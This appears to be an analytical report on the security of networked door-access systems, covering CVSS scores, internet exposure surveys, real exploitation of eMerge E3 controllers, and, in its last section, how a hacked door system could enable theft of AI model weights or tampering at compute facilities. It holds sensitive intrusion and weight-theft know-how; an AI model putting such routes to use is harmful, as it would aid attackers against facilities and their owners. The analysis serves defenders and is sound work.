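CVE-2026-21655 in C-CURE 9000 is rated "none" for every type of harm to other systems under CVSS version 4. The ratings are the same for AC2000 and for the built-in accounts in exos, even though NVD describes those accounts as able to open doors.

The people who scored these flaws may have counted the server, the controllers and the doors as one system. That would be defensible, but the score doesn't show whether they did. The two scores for AC2000 are also inconsistent, because the version 3.1 score includes harm spreading beyond the vulnerable software and the version 4 score includes none. A "none" in these fields is therefore not evidence that a building's doors are safe.

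### One console for the network and the doors

Ubiquiti's UniFi OS Server manages office networks and, at some sites, cameras and doors. In June 2026, the Russian news report *Умные двери откроются сами* ("Smart doors will open by themselves"; Antipov, 2026) described how the security company Bishop Fox had gained root access to the server without a login. Versions up to 5.0.6 were vulnerable.

The attack combined three flaws. Two, CVE-2026-34908 and CVE-2026-34909, affected the gateway that determines which requests need a login. The gateway checked one form of a request's web address but used another to forward the request, so a request that appeared public could reach an internal service. The third, CVE-2026-34910, was in a service that updates software packages. The service inserted a package name from the request into a command without checking it, much as the VertX discovery service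 did with its blink count.

Bishop Fox first tested the flaws with a harmless request that only delayed the server's reply. In a separate demonstration, its researchers read a protected system file as root. They did not open a door or change a badge, so the title of Antipov's report overstates what the test showed. The text describes control of doors only as a possible result where such equipment is connected.

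A console that manages both the network and the doors has a weakness that a separate door server lacks. Many owners protect their door controllers by keeping them on a part of the network that office computers can't reach. If the shared console sets those boundaries, an intruder with root access to it may be able to remove them. The console also held passwords for the Wi-Fi and remote access, which could let the intruder return later by another route.

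Ubiquiti fixed the flaws in version 5.0.8. The gateway now checks the same form of the address that it forwards, and the update service checks package names and no longer passes them to the shell. Ubiquiti also removed some unnecessary privileges.

If outsiders could reach the console before the update, Antipov advises owners to look for suspicious requests and replace the stored secrets. If they confirm a break-in, he advises restoring the system from a trusted image. Owners whose console manages doors should also check the access list by hand. A badge added by an intruder is ordinary data, so a software update will not remove it, and restoring a backup made after the break-in will bring it back.

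## What "remotely exploitable" requires in practice

Most of the flaws described so far are labelled "remotely exploitable", which means only that an attacker can deliver the attack over a network. It does not mean that someone on another continent could necessarily let an accomplice into the building. Whether anyone gets through a door also depends on how the owner installed the equipment and on what happens at the door itself.

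### Three kinds of distance

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for the CVSS severity scale from the nonprofit FIRST, defines four values for where an attacker must be. An attacker can exploit a "Network" flaw from across a router, possibly from anywhere on the internet, but an "Adjacent" flaw only from nearby on the network, such as from the same local segment. A "Local" flaw requires a keyboard, a login session or a user the attacker can trick, and a "Physical" flaw requires touching the device.

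"Remotely exploitable" is the usual name for the Network value. According to CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a reference page that reproduces the old definitions, the first version of the metric offered only "local" and "remote". Later versions separated the local segment from wider networks, but none separates a company's network from the internet. An analyst has to choose Network if the attack can cross a router, even if every owner keeps the device behind a firewall. For a building's owner, there are three cases:

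| Where the attacker starts | CVSS value | Who could be there |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet | Network | Anyone |
| Elsewhere on the company's network | Network | Staff, contractors, or an intruder who controls an office computer |
| On the same local segment as the device | Network or Adjacent | Someone connected to that segment, or an intruder who controls another device on it |

*Anviz Multiple Products* (2026), a CISA advisory on Anviz's terminals and management software, includes flaws with three different CVSS attack vector ratings. CISA rates one flaw Network because an attacker can use it across a network to make the CX7 terminal take a photograph. It rates another Adjacent because the attacker must be on the same network to inject false traffic into Anviz's CrossChex software. A cryptographic key built into the CX7's software is rated Local, although someone who extracts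 it may be able to decrypt messages from many other terminals.

### The five premises

A network attack becomes a physical entry only if all of these are true:

1. The attacker can reach the device.
2. The device is unpatched or insecurely configured.
3. The attacker knows which relay serves which door.
4. Someone is there to walk through.
5. Nothing independent of the door system stops or notices that person.

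An entry can't be more likely than its least likely premise, and it is usually less likely. In an invented example where each of the five premises holds half the time, independently of the others, all five hold about once in 32 attempts. Real premises are not independent. For example, an owner who puts a controller on the internet is probably more likely to leave its default password in place.

The fourth premise greatly reduces the number of possible attackers. FIRST rates Network flaws as more severe partly because more people can attack across a network than can touch a device. That reasoning holds for data theft, but a burglary still needs a person at the door, who can be seen and arrested. Adding a badge to the access list makes this premise easier to meet, because the intruder can choose which night to come.

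The fifth depends on the building. A guard at a desk, a camera on a separate network or a mechanical lock can defeat an attack even after it has fully compromised the controller. Data centers usually have several of these safeguards.

Only the first two premises need to hold for an attacker to copy staff records or stop badges from working. A remote flaw can therefore cause a lot of harm even if it doesn't let anyone into the building.

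### Reaching a controller from inside

Stockenreitner and Schober's account of the dormakaba system includes a table of what an attacker needs for each of 20 findings. The totals are:

| What the attacker needs | Findings |
|---|---|
| Network access only | 10 |
| Network access and a built-in password | 1 |
| Network access and a login | 1 |
| Access to the management server, in two cases with a built-in secret | 4 |
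| Physical access to a device | 3 |
| A firmware file and a built-in password | 1 |

All four ways of opening doors in the table require network access. Stockenreitner and Schober report making the relay click with two of them. They acknowledge that an attacker may have no way onto the network without already being inside the company.

Published tests often assume that the attacker is already connected to the building's network. *Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (2019), which used a laboratory system with cameras, heating and access control, makes this assumption. It mentions workstations, devices exposed to the internet and stolen credentials as possible ways in. These are all familiar from ordinary office network intrusions, but the study did not test how often they lead to a door controller.

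The best evidence on this premise comes from Stockenreitner and Schober's observations at clients' sites. An office might have separate controllers for the visitor area, the staff area and the server room. Locked doors separate these areas, but the controllers often share one network with no adequate barrier between them. An intruder who takes over the visitor area's controller can then attack the server room's controller without first passing the doors in between. The researchers found this weakness in almost all the installations they had seen and say it affects every manufacturer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59097*, the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the dormakaba unlock flaw, likewise attributes network access to poor segmentation and missing internal firewalls.

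"Almost all" is the impression of two experienced testers, and nobody has surveyed a random sample of buildings. But installers have a reason to put every controller on one network, since there is less to configure and the doors work just as well.

During client assessments, Stockenreitner and Schober also found some controllers installed on the unsecured side, contrary to dormakaba's instructions. They saw others under benches in the check-in area of a very large European airport.

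### Terminals on the public side of the wall

A card reader that only relays badge data to the controller is a poor route into the company network because it is not itself connected to that network. Many fingerprint and face terminals offer a better route because they are small computers with an Ethernet connection.

Owners often add such a terminal beside the card reader so that a stolen badge alone can't open the door. But this also puts a connection to the internal network on the public side of the wall, protected only by a few accessible screws. Stockenreitner and Schober concluded that in several cases the second check had made the building less secure. They have seen the problem with terminals from several makers.

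This layout changes the argument because someone who gains network access at the terminal is already standing at the door, can see which door it is, and can walk through it. That meets the first, third and fourth premises together. But the attacker has to tamper with equipment in public, which makes the fifth premise harder to meet.

Some terminals also do work that used to take place behind the wall. *Identified and Authorized*, a 2020 Trend Micro study by Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues, tested four face-recognition products. In three, the terminal compared the faces itself. This approach, called edge computing, avoids sending every photograph to a server, but it leaves a more powerful computer that does more of the system's work in an exposed place.

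The results varied a good deal:

- **ZKTeco FaceDepot-7B:** The terminal identified itself to its server with a secret value sent unencrypted. Someone who captured this value could register a new person, whom every connected terminal would recognize after the next synchronization. The value still worked two weeks later.
- **Megvii Koala:** A separate relay near the door obeyed an "open" message from any device on the local network. The cable that powered the tablet on the wall also connected it to that network. Megvii fixed the relay problem in units produced from August 2020.
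- **Telpo TPS980:** The researchers could obtain the administrator's password using only the serial number printed on the back of the terminal. All terminals on the same customer's cloud account shared that password.
- **Hikvision DS-K1T606MF:** User details and photographs leaked through network traffic, but the researchers could not create a user or impersonate the server.

The ZKTeco test went further than the published tests of management servers such as exos and C-CURE by adding a person to the list of people the doors admit. It took place on an isolated laboratory network, so it supports the claim about what happens after an attacker gets onto the network but doesn't show how hard it is to get onto one.

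The Anviz advisory of April 2026 shows that terminals still have flaws of this kind. It lists 12 flaws, ten of them in the CX2 Lite and CX7. The most severe, CVE-2026-35546, scores 9.8 and lets someone without a login upload firmware and run code on either model. A related flaw, CVE-2026-40066, lets an attacker supply an update package that the terminal runs without verifying it. CISA describes the second attack as unauthenticated but scores it at 8.8, as though it required a basic login, so either the description or the score must be wrong.

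CISA lists every firmware version as affected. Anviz did not respond to the agency's attempts to coordinate, and the advisory offers no patch, only the company's contact page. CISA knew of no attacks when it published the advisory, which does not describe any test on a door. An intruder who controls a terminal can presumably open the door if the terminal switches the lock itself. If a separate controller inside makes the decision, the intruder has mainly gained a foothold on the network.

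### Counting devices on the internet

An attacker who finds a door system on the open internet does not need to get into the building's network first. Several companies and researchers have counted such systems, but they counted different things.

Modat's *Doors Wide Open* (2025) reports the largest count, more than 49,000 exposed access management devices. Modat found them in early 2025 using the internet-scanning platform it sells. The count excludes devices in residential buildings and includes systems that admit vehicles by license plate. Italy had 16,678, about a third of the total, followed by Mexico with 5,940 and Vietnam with 5,035. The United States had 1,966, Canada 1,040 and the Netherlands 147. This uneven distribution suggests that a few products or local installers' habits account for much of the total, though Modat does not discuss this.

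Modat's figure of 49,000 counts devices that answered a scan. A system that shows a login page and has a good password is exposed, but a stranger can't use it. Modat describes individual systems on which its researchers could see and alter employees' details, or on which anyone could change the list of permitted license plates, but it does not say how many of the 49,000 were like that. The count therefore doesn't support the description of thousands of organizations as "physically vulnerable" in Modat's subtitle.

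In *Breaking into dozens of apartments in five minutes*, Daigle reports a much smaller survey, with a clearer result, of the Hirsch Enterphone MESH, an entry system for apartment buildings. After noticing one, Daigle looked up its manual on a phone and found that it had a default password. A search engine for connected devices later returned 742 results, or 659 after removing duplicates. Daigle tested these automatically, and 89 accepted the default password, 71 of them in Canada.

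That is 14% of all the systems in the results. But most of the records were old, and many of the systems had probably gone offline since. Among systems seen in the past year, the share was 43%, which is the better estimate of what an attacker would find today. Anyone who logged in could register new key fobs or unlock an entrance, though Daigle does not report unlocking one.

The dormakaba controllers were much rarer online. Stockenreitner and Schober found only a few dozen over several months, in clusters mostly in Spain and the Netherlands. The researchers think these were most likely forgotten or misconfigured test systems. Test controllers may not be connected to any door.

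Broader surveys are harder to apply to doors. Censys' *New on the Map* (2026), from another scanning company, cites a count of more than 16,000 exposed systems using KNX, a standard for building controls. KNX can operate door locks, but also lights and heating, and the count does not separate them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* gives preliminary findings from a Censys study of the United States and Britain, in which building controls made up over 80% of the exposed administration pages. Most of these may have nothing to do with doors.

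Counts of the same equipment can also differ. After attacks on Minnesota water systems in July 2026, Censys reported 4,148 exposed Rockwell hosts, one of several differing counts that Cheek (2026) discusses in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. A scan may not show who owns a device. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of some 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often lists only the telephone company.

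Some door controllers are therefore directly exposed to the internet, and attackers have exploited this in at least one product, Linear eMerge. No survey gives the share of door controllers that are online, because nobody knows how many exist. At a large, well-run site, an attack is more likely to come from inside the site's own network than directly from the internet.

### Unpatched or insecurely configured

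The evidence for the second premise is strong for some products but limited for the field as a whole. The older dormakaba controllers with unchanged default passwords met this premise, as did the fully updated Mercury board that Trellix attacked and every Anviz CX7 when CISA published its advisory.

However, these cases overstate the problem in one respect, because researchers publish only the products in which they found flaws, and an internet scan finds only the owners who were careless enough to put their systems online. Stockenreitner and Schober published 18 months after dormakaba began issuing fixes, and wrote that readers' devices were quite likely already up to date. But for three of the exos flaws, their post lists all versions as affected until someone makes changes by hand, so a server with the latest update could still be vulnerable.

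Manufacturers and owners disagree about who is at fault when a default password is left unchanged. Hirsch told Daigle that owners of the vulnerable systems had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to change it. NVD's *CVE-2025-26793 Detail* includes this view but also notes that the system never prompts the administrator to change the password, which takes many steps. The 43% figure suggests that a recommendation in a manual is a weak safeguard. According to TechSpot, a Hirsch product manager said the company had since contacted customers about following the manual.

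### Knowing which door

To open a chosen door, an attacker has to know which entry in the software controls it. An outsider who guesses a dormakaba controller's identifier still does not know whether the relay unlocks the server room or a bicycle shed.

Working out which network command controls which piece of equipment can be confusing. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) describes tracing the lighting controls in a model building at a hackathon in Switzerland. The labels on the equipment did not match the identifiers on the network, and Verush needed two software tools, wiring diagrams and a look at the hardware to match commands to rooms.

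Verush then sent a command to set a light to 50%. The controller confirmed the command, but the light stayed at 100%. BACnet, the protocol involved, gives each command a priority, and a higher-priority command was holding the light at that level. This was a single test on lights, but an intruder working on doors remotely could also receive confirmation of a command that had no effect.

Many systems provide information that helps an intruder. VertX controllers returned door names to anyone who queried them. The Enterphone page showed the building's address and entrances, along with a log covering several years that revealed when residents usually came home. The CX7's camera can show an attacker where the terminal is. An accomplice in the corridor can also listen for the lock to click.

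An attacker may also avoid the question by unlocking every door on a controller, which the dormakaba flaw allowed. This is more likely to attract attention, but that may not matter in the middle of the night. The third premise is the weakest obstacle of the first three. It can delay an intruder who has no inside knowledge, but an owner shouldn't rely on it.

### Why a score of 10 is not a probability

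The scores in advisories and news reports are usually base scores. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Comparing the scoring rules with the five premises shows why:

| Premise | Treatment in the base score |
|---|---|
| The attacker can reach the device | Considers the type of connection but ignores a site's own firewalls |
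| The device is unpatched or insecurely configured | Assumes that it is |
| The attacker knows which relay serves which door | Assumes general knowledge of the target's configuration |
| Someone is there to walk through | Leaves this out |
| Nothing independent stops or notices that person | Leaves this out |

A CVSS version 4 score reflects a flaw's place in a ranking of severity, not a percentage. To build the ranking, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. It then ranked the groups with the method used to rank chess players and fitted the ranking to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most severe.

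Owners can adjust a vulnerability's severity score for their own site, but the score may barely change. In FIRST's example, moving a vulnerable database to a secure network that can't be reached from the internet lowers its score from 5.1 to 4.9. Moving a door controller to such a network could exclude nearly all potential attackers.

VertX, Mercury and Enterphone all had flaws scored 10, though under different versions of CVSS. An attacker would normally have to get onto the building's network before exploiting the VertX and Mercury flaws, but needed only a web browser and a password printed in the manual to get into an Enterphone system. Under FIRST's rules, an unchanged default password counts as no login, which helps explain Enterphone's high score.

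The Enterphone ratings in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-7241 · Hirsch · Hirsch Enterphone Mesh* (2025) include an adjustment for human safety, which is not part of the base score and which the other scores may not include. The built-in exos accounts, which can also open doors, received 9.3 with no harm recorded beyond the vulnerable system. The difference between 9.3 and Enterphone's 10 may therefore reflect how the analysts accounted for the safety of people behind the doors, and it does not show which building a burglar could enter more easily.

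## What attackers are known to have done

Attackers have been breaking into internet-connected door controllers since at least 2020. Those investigators have described wanted computing power and a foothold on the network, and nobody has reported that they opened a door.

Writers on door security often treat very different events as "attacks", and these support different conclusions:

| Kind of evidence | What happens | Example | What it supports |
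|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers attack equipment they own | Trellix's test door | The attack can open a door |
| Authorized test | Testers attack a working system with its owner's permission | Tomaschik's test of iSTAR door modules | A real site was open to the attack |
| Exploitation for another purpose | Attackers take over a controller and ignore the doors | Linear eMerge E3 | Strangers can reach and control real controllers |
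| Hostile entry | An intruder hacks the door system and someone walks in | None in the published accounts of VertX, Mercury, dormakaba, iSTAR or eMerge | The whole chain works for a criminal |

With a building manager's permission, an IBM team broke into the central server that controlled several sites in North America. The team found devices connected directly to the internet, shared passwords and previously unknown flaws. The server ran building automation, and the test did not target doors.

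Such an entry may have happened even though the last row is empty. A police file or insurance claim could record a case without mentioning the controller.

### Early warnings about the eMerge E3

The Linear eMerge E3 is a door controller that hosts a website where administrators manage badges and doors. One system can control up to 128 doors. Its maker, Nortek Security & Control, now belongs to the Italian company Nice. Customers include banks, clinics, shops and hotels.

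Gjoko Krstic of the security company Applied Risk spent about a year testing building products from four makers and found more than 100 flaws. The company's *I Own Your Building (Management System)* (2019) describes the most consequential, CVE-2019-7256. Like the VertX flaw, it is a command injection that needs no login and gives root access, but it is in the controller's website.

Others had warned about the same software. In 2016 Andrew Griffiths reported five flaws in a controller from the Korean company Sicunet that runs essentially the same firmware as the E3. One let someone without a login run code, and another was a fixed root password. Griffiths tried several times to contact the vendor, without success. In February 2018 a US government advisory, CISA's *Nortek Linear eMerge E3 Series*, reported a different command injection flaw in the E3 itself. According to Applied Risk, Nortek's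 later firmware did not fix most of these problems.

In May 2018, Applied Risk found flaws in products from four makers. Three of them released patches, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 Flaws Expose Buildings to Hacker Attacks*, but Applied Risk could not get the fourth, Nortek, to engage with the details. Nortek told SecurityWeek that it had already fixed the problems, although Applied Risk had not yet been able to send it a description of them. In November 2019, Applied Risk published everything, including working attack code, arguing that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security.

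### Mass attacks from January 2020

The monitoring company Bad Packets reported the first attacks on January 9, 2020, about two months after the code came out. By early February, the firewall maker SonicWall was recording tens of thousands of attempts a day, aimed at more than 100 countries. According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Linear eMerge Access Controllers Exploited in the Wild*, a successful attack made the controller download malicious software. The attackers could then use the controller in distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many hijacked devices flood a website with traffic until it stops responding.

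The published code probably helped the attackers by saving them the work of finding the flaw. Skilled attackers could have found it themselves, because researchers had been reporting similar flaws since 2016. Applied Risk had hoped that publishing the code would put pressure on the manufacturer, but attackers acted before the manufacturer did.

Attack code for VertX controllers has been public since 2018, but no comparable wave of attacks has been reported. This is probably because VertX controllers normally sit inside a company's network, while many E3s had a web page open to the whole internet. An attacker's program can send the same request to millions of addresses and keep any device that responds, so the attacker does not need to know that some of the devices control doors.

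### The 2,300 devices were exposed, not compromised

Paganini (2020), in *Attackers are hacking NSC Linear eMerge E3 building access systems*, mistakenly reports at the start that hackers had already compromised more than 2,300 E3 systems. The number comes from Applied Risk, which in 2019 found 2,375 eMerge devices listed in a search engine for connected devices. Paganini quotes that count and describes it correctly later in the article.

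Applied Risk's count included 1,775 exposed E3 controllers. SecurityWeek reported that over 2,300 potentially affected devices were exposed, which is a much better figure but still too high for this flaw, because Applied Risk's total also included 600 units of the eMerge50P, a separate product with its own flaws. In June 2020 the maker wrote of "tens of thousands" of installed systems, so the exposed controllers were probably less than a tenth of the total.

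SonicWall's figure of tens of thousands of attempts a day doesn't show how many controllers the attackers took over either. Its firewalls recorded attempts against its customers, most of whom presumably had no E3. Fewer than 2,000 E3s were on the internet, so most of the attempts must have hit other equipment or the same controllers repeatedly. Nobody has published a count of the E3s that attackers took over.

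In *Following the Trail of Flax Typhoon to Uncover Newly Discovered Vulnerabilities*, Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck reports finding nearly 12,000 apparent E3s online in 2024. Roughly 10,000 were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to record attacks. Only a handful of the real devices were still vulnerable to the 2019 flaw. Censys excluded decoys and counted 2,706 E3 login pages in late 2024, 95% of them in the United States. The two surveys used different methods, but together they suggest that most owners of exposed E3s had updated the firmware but left the controller on the internet.

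### The long wait for a fix

It is hard to tell when owners could first get a fix. NSC promised better protection against cyber threats in a June 2020 press release, *Significantly Upgraded Linear® e3 Firmware Delivers Enhanced Security*, but didn't name the flaw.

Three years later, in May 2023, Linear (2023) acknowledged compromises of some of its telephone-entry products, a sister line that controls two to 36 doors. It advised owners to take them off public internet addresses until it had a permanent solution. The manufacturer's admission is better evidence of successful attacks than any count of attempts, though the bulletin doesn't describe what the attackers did.

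In a second bulletin that summer, on the E3, Linear (2023) listed signs of a compromised unit, such as a missing hardware address on the license page, and urged customers to update. It also warned that the update alone might not stop every outside attack. In October, Nice (2023) was still working on "permanent enhancements" and referred customers to another company that sold a firewall.

CISA's March 5, 2024 advisory, *Nice Linear eMerge E3-Series*, lists 12 of the flaws Krstic found and gives CVE-2019-7256 a score of 10. It tells owners to install the latest firmware. The last affected version listed is 1.00-06, which implies that 1.00-07 contains the fix, but the advisory doesn't include a release date for 1.00-07. Owners waited about five months after the first reported attacks if the June 2020 release included the fix, and may have waited more than three years if it didn't.

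On March 25, 2024, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which many organizations use to decide what to patch first. The entry, reproduced by GCVE (2019), sets a deadline of April 15 and lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown". An owner who relied on the catalog would have learned of the attacks more than four years after Bad Packets' report.

### Raptor Train

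A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under one operator's control. In September 2024, three American agencies described one run by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with links to the government. FBI, CNMF and NSA's *People’s Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) reports that it had more than 260,000 devices that June, nearly half in the United States. The advisory lists CVE-2019-7256 among the flaws the operators used.

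Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, calls the botnet Raptor Train and thinks its operators are probably Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The operators could hide the origin of an attack by routing their traffic through a hijacked device in an ordinary American business. In December 2023 they used the botnet to scan networks belonging to the US military, government agencies and defense contractors. They could also launch denial-of-service attacks, but Black Lotus Labs had not seen them do so.

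Their control software included a tool for attacking conventional computer networks through the hijacked devices. A door controller could be useful for this because it may connect to the same internal network as the office computers. Neither account describes an intrusion that began at a door controller.

The number of E3s in the botnet is unknown. Black Lotus Labs names routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices, but doesn't mention door controllers. The agencies' figures give a rough upper limit of about 3,900 E3s in June 2024. That is the number of devices in the botnet, 1.5% of the total, that had ARM processors, as did the E3 equipment that Applied Risk tested. Many of those devices were probably routers and cameras. The number of E3s could have been zero at that point, because the agencies' list combines flaws used to recruit devices with flaws used to attack further victims.

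Anyone who used this flaw on an E3 had root access and could in principle have unlocked its doors. But Raptor Train's methods suggest that its operators had no interest in particular buildings. Their software ran only in memory and mostly could not survive a restart. A hijacked device stayed in the botnet for an average of 17 days, and the operators replaced the ones they lost. A burglar or spy would instead want lasting control of one controller at a known address.

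### The 2024 flaw

In September 2024 the research group SSD Disclosure published a working attack on another command injection flaw in the E3. Baines gave it the identifier CVE-2024-9441. The flaw is in the forgotten-password feature, which visitors can use without logging in. A second attack program appeared the day after VulnCheck issued the identifier. This time VulnCheck (2024) found vulnerable systems online.

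Owners who had followed Linear's earlier advice were still vulnerable. Its 2023 bulletin recommended a firmware version ending in "09c", apparently the same as version 0.32-09c, which SC Media lists as vulnerable. Version 1.00-07 is also vulnerable.

CISA's *Nice Linear eMerge E3*, published in April 2025, reports that Nice had not said whether or when it would develop a patch. The advice was again to keep the controller off the internet and behind a firewall.

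Baines expected attacks soon. CISA had received no reports of any by April 2025. In July 2026, the record kept by GCVE (2024) showed public attack code but no known exploitation. That is mildly reassuring, though the record's exploitation rating dates from the day the identifier was published, and nobody seems to have revised it since.

Attackers still try to exploit the older flaw, CVE-2019-7256. Decoys run by the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation recorded about three attempts a day in the 90 days to November 2, 2026. In October they also recorded an attempt on a related E3 flaw, CVE-2019-7254, according to GCVE (2019). Three attempts a day is far fewer than SonicWall's tens of thousands, but SonicWall monitored far more places, so comparing the two figures can't measure the decline.

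GCVE's record for the 2019 flaw also includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. The score was 97% in November 2026. It covers attempts anywhere in the world, including on decoys, and doesn't estimate the chance that an attack on a given building will succeed.

### Ransomware at a county jail

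Attackers can also disable doors unintentionally. On January 5, 2022, ransomware, which locks an organization's computers until their owner pays, hit the government of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, whose jail holds about 1,200 people. StateScoop's *Ransomware attack prompted county jail to put inmates in lockdown* (2022) draws on the account the county's lawyers gave a federal court.

The jail's automatic doors stopped working, and staff had to use keys. The doors were working again that evening, but the cameras were still offline the following week. The jail kept most inmates in their cells because staff could not safely supervise them elsewhere without cameras. Employees sat in the parking lot to look up inmate records because there was no internet connection inside.

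StateScoop reports no escape and no sign that the attackers knew about the doors. It does not explain why the doors failed. The ransomware may have reached the computers that ran them, or staff may have shut down a system that the doors depended on. Keys made the door failure manageable, but the cameras failed on the same day, and a site needs its cameras most when its doors are not working.

### Two explanations for a thin record

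Perhaps there are few reports because intruders have easier ways in. A thief can follow an employee through a door, steal a badge or break a window without having to find the right network, controller and relay. The E3 attacks fit this explanation fairly well. Attackers had years to exploit controllers on the public internet, and the only uses anyone has described involved other people's networks. But botnet operators' behavior is weak evidence of what burglars would do, because the operators were often on another continent and had nobody on site to enter the building.

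Break-ins through compromised door controllers may go unnoticed. Trellix showed that an intruder with root access can open a door without the server logging it. If the malware ran in memory, as Raptor Train's did, an owner who restarts a malfunctioning controller may also erase the only evidence. Investigators who find no forced lock and no odd log entry may suspect an employee and never examine the controller.

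There is good evidence that this equipment gets too little testing. Applied Risk found its 100-odd flaws in only five products, and didn't pursue some leads for lack of time. Marek, Oberli and colleagues report in *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* that participants in a hackathon on building-automation equipment found critical flaws, including command injection. Few people can have looked for flaws before if these testers found so much. But this supports only half of the second explanation, because it shows that intruders would have plenty of flaws to use, not that they use them to get through doors.

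Recent attacks on refrigeration are a useful comparison. In October 2026, hackers set refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of European supermarkets to defrost, according to Arghire's *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (2026). Hackers also changed the settings at three French plasma stores, but alarms and staff prevented any loss, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* (2026). By November, American agencies were warning that such attacks could cause fires (The Hacker News, *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses*, 2026).

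Some attackers will use building equipment to cause physical damage. They could do this remotely, whereas someone has to be there to walk through an unlocked door, which supports the view that door attacks are rare. But a door that opens and closes at night leaves no visible damage, unlike the spoiled food that the supermarkets could hardly overlook, and this supports the view that door attacks go unnoticed.

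Both explanations predict that newspapers will report few cases, so the silence can't decide between them. Other observations could:

| Observation | If intruders have easier ways in | If entries go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that police solve | Stolen badges, forced doors and help from insiders account for nearly all | A few confessions or seized computers reveal hacked doors |
| Controllers examined after a takeover | Botnet software and little else | Sometimes an added badge or a changed schedule |
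| Camera footage compared with door logs | The two match, apart from ordinary errors | Some people appear on camera with no matching entry |
| Authorized tests that include the door network | Testers usually get in another way first | Testers often open doors, and guards don't notice |

Where the cameras are independent of the door system, comparing footage with the logs would be the most informative, because it doesn't require anyone to have suspected a break-in.

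The first explanation is probably right for ordinary burglary. Burglars want to steal valuables, and the owner will notice the loss whatever is in the log, so they gain little by hiding the entry. The record is much less informative about intruders who want to copy data or plant a device without the owner knowing they were there. They have a reason to take the harder route, and their successful entries are the least likely to become public.

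## What a compromised door system means for a compute facility

A compute facility is a data center or other site where companies train or run AI models. The most valuable things inside may be the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. One is "evasion of physical access control systems", which includes exploiting flaws in digital locks, alarms and cameras.

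There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone entering an AI compute facility through a hacked door system. RAND looked for real examples of each attack method, and for this one it cites only hotel locks and security cameras. In the closest example, an attacker used a homemade device to exploit a flaw in Onity hotel locks and break into dozens of rooms. The attacker had to be at each door and did not use a network.

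### Three meanings of "blurring"

People in security often say that the line between cyber and physical security is blurring. *PACT*, a community-built catalog of physical attack methods, extends MITRE's catalog of hacking methods so that organizations can map attacks that combine the two. The claim that the line is blurring can mean at least three things, some of which have better evidence than others.

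A network attack on a door system could let someone physically enter a compute facility. Trellix's test door shows that this is possible, but a real entry requires all five of the earlier premises to hold.

A compromised door system can also let attackers into the facility to set up a network attack. There is much better evidence from real crimes that physical entry can be used this way. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London branch of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

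Finally, a facility's physical and network defenses can fail from a single cause. An intruder who controls a console that manages both the office network and the doors doesn't need to break into each separately. A network failure can also disable doors and computers together, even without an intruder.

The best-protected computers have no connection to the outside world, so a hacker can't reach them directly. But the door controllers in the same building may be on an ordinary network. A hacker who takes control of them could open the doors for an accomplice, who could then attack the isolated computers in person.

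### What an intruder could do in the server hall

An intruder among the servers could steal equipment, tamper with it or damage it. Encryption, locks, guards and cameras give quite different protection against each.

According to RAND, thieves entered a Chicago data center, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. If the weights on a stolen drive are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, the thief gets only the hardware. RAND expects this protection from its second security level up. Without it, the thief could get all the weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them over a network is slow and easier to notice, but a person can carry drives holding that much in a bag.

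Encryption is less effective against tampering, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND warns that an intruder can leave behind a device or program that captures a password or key when an authorized person next logs in. It also mentions a USB cable that costs only $180 and contains a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer.

Confidential computing addresses part of this problem by using features of the chip to protect data while the computer is working on it, even from other software on the same machine. Many of the experts RAND interviewed saw it as the next strategic step in protecting weights. However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats these features are meant to resist. Few organizations have the skill and equipment to read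 secrets out of a protected chip, but an intelligence agency may have them.

An intruder can interrupt a training run by cutting cables or damaging the cooling, even without being able to read any of the data. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights and leaves out this kind of sabotage, so its rankings are of little use for assessing the danger.

| Protection | Against theft of a drive | Against tampering | Against sabotage |
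|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Makes the data unreadable if the key is elsewhere | Can fail if a planted device captures the key | No help |
| Locked cage | Causes delay | Causes delay | Covers the servers, but perhaps not the power and cooling |
| Guards | Can catch the thief on the way out | Have to arrive in time, or know to search afterwards | Have to arrive before the damage |
| Independent cameras | Help identify the thief | Show which machines to inspect | Help explain the damage |

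A door log that doesn't record an intruder's entry helps someone who wants to tamper with machines much more than it helps a thief. The owner will notice a missing drive anyway, but a planted device works only while nobody knows about it. If cameras show that a stranger spent two minutes at a particular rack, the owner can take those machines out of service and change the keys.

### One site without its door system

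Calder Point, a fictional compute facility, has nine layers of protection. Suppose an intruder gains full control of its door-management server, and an accomplice arrives at the gate at 2 a.m.

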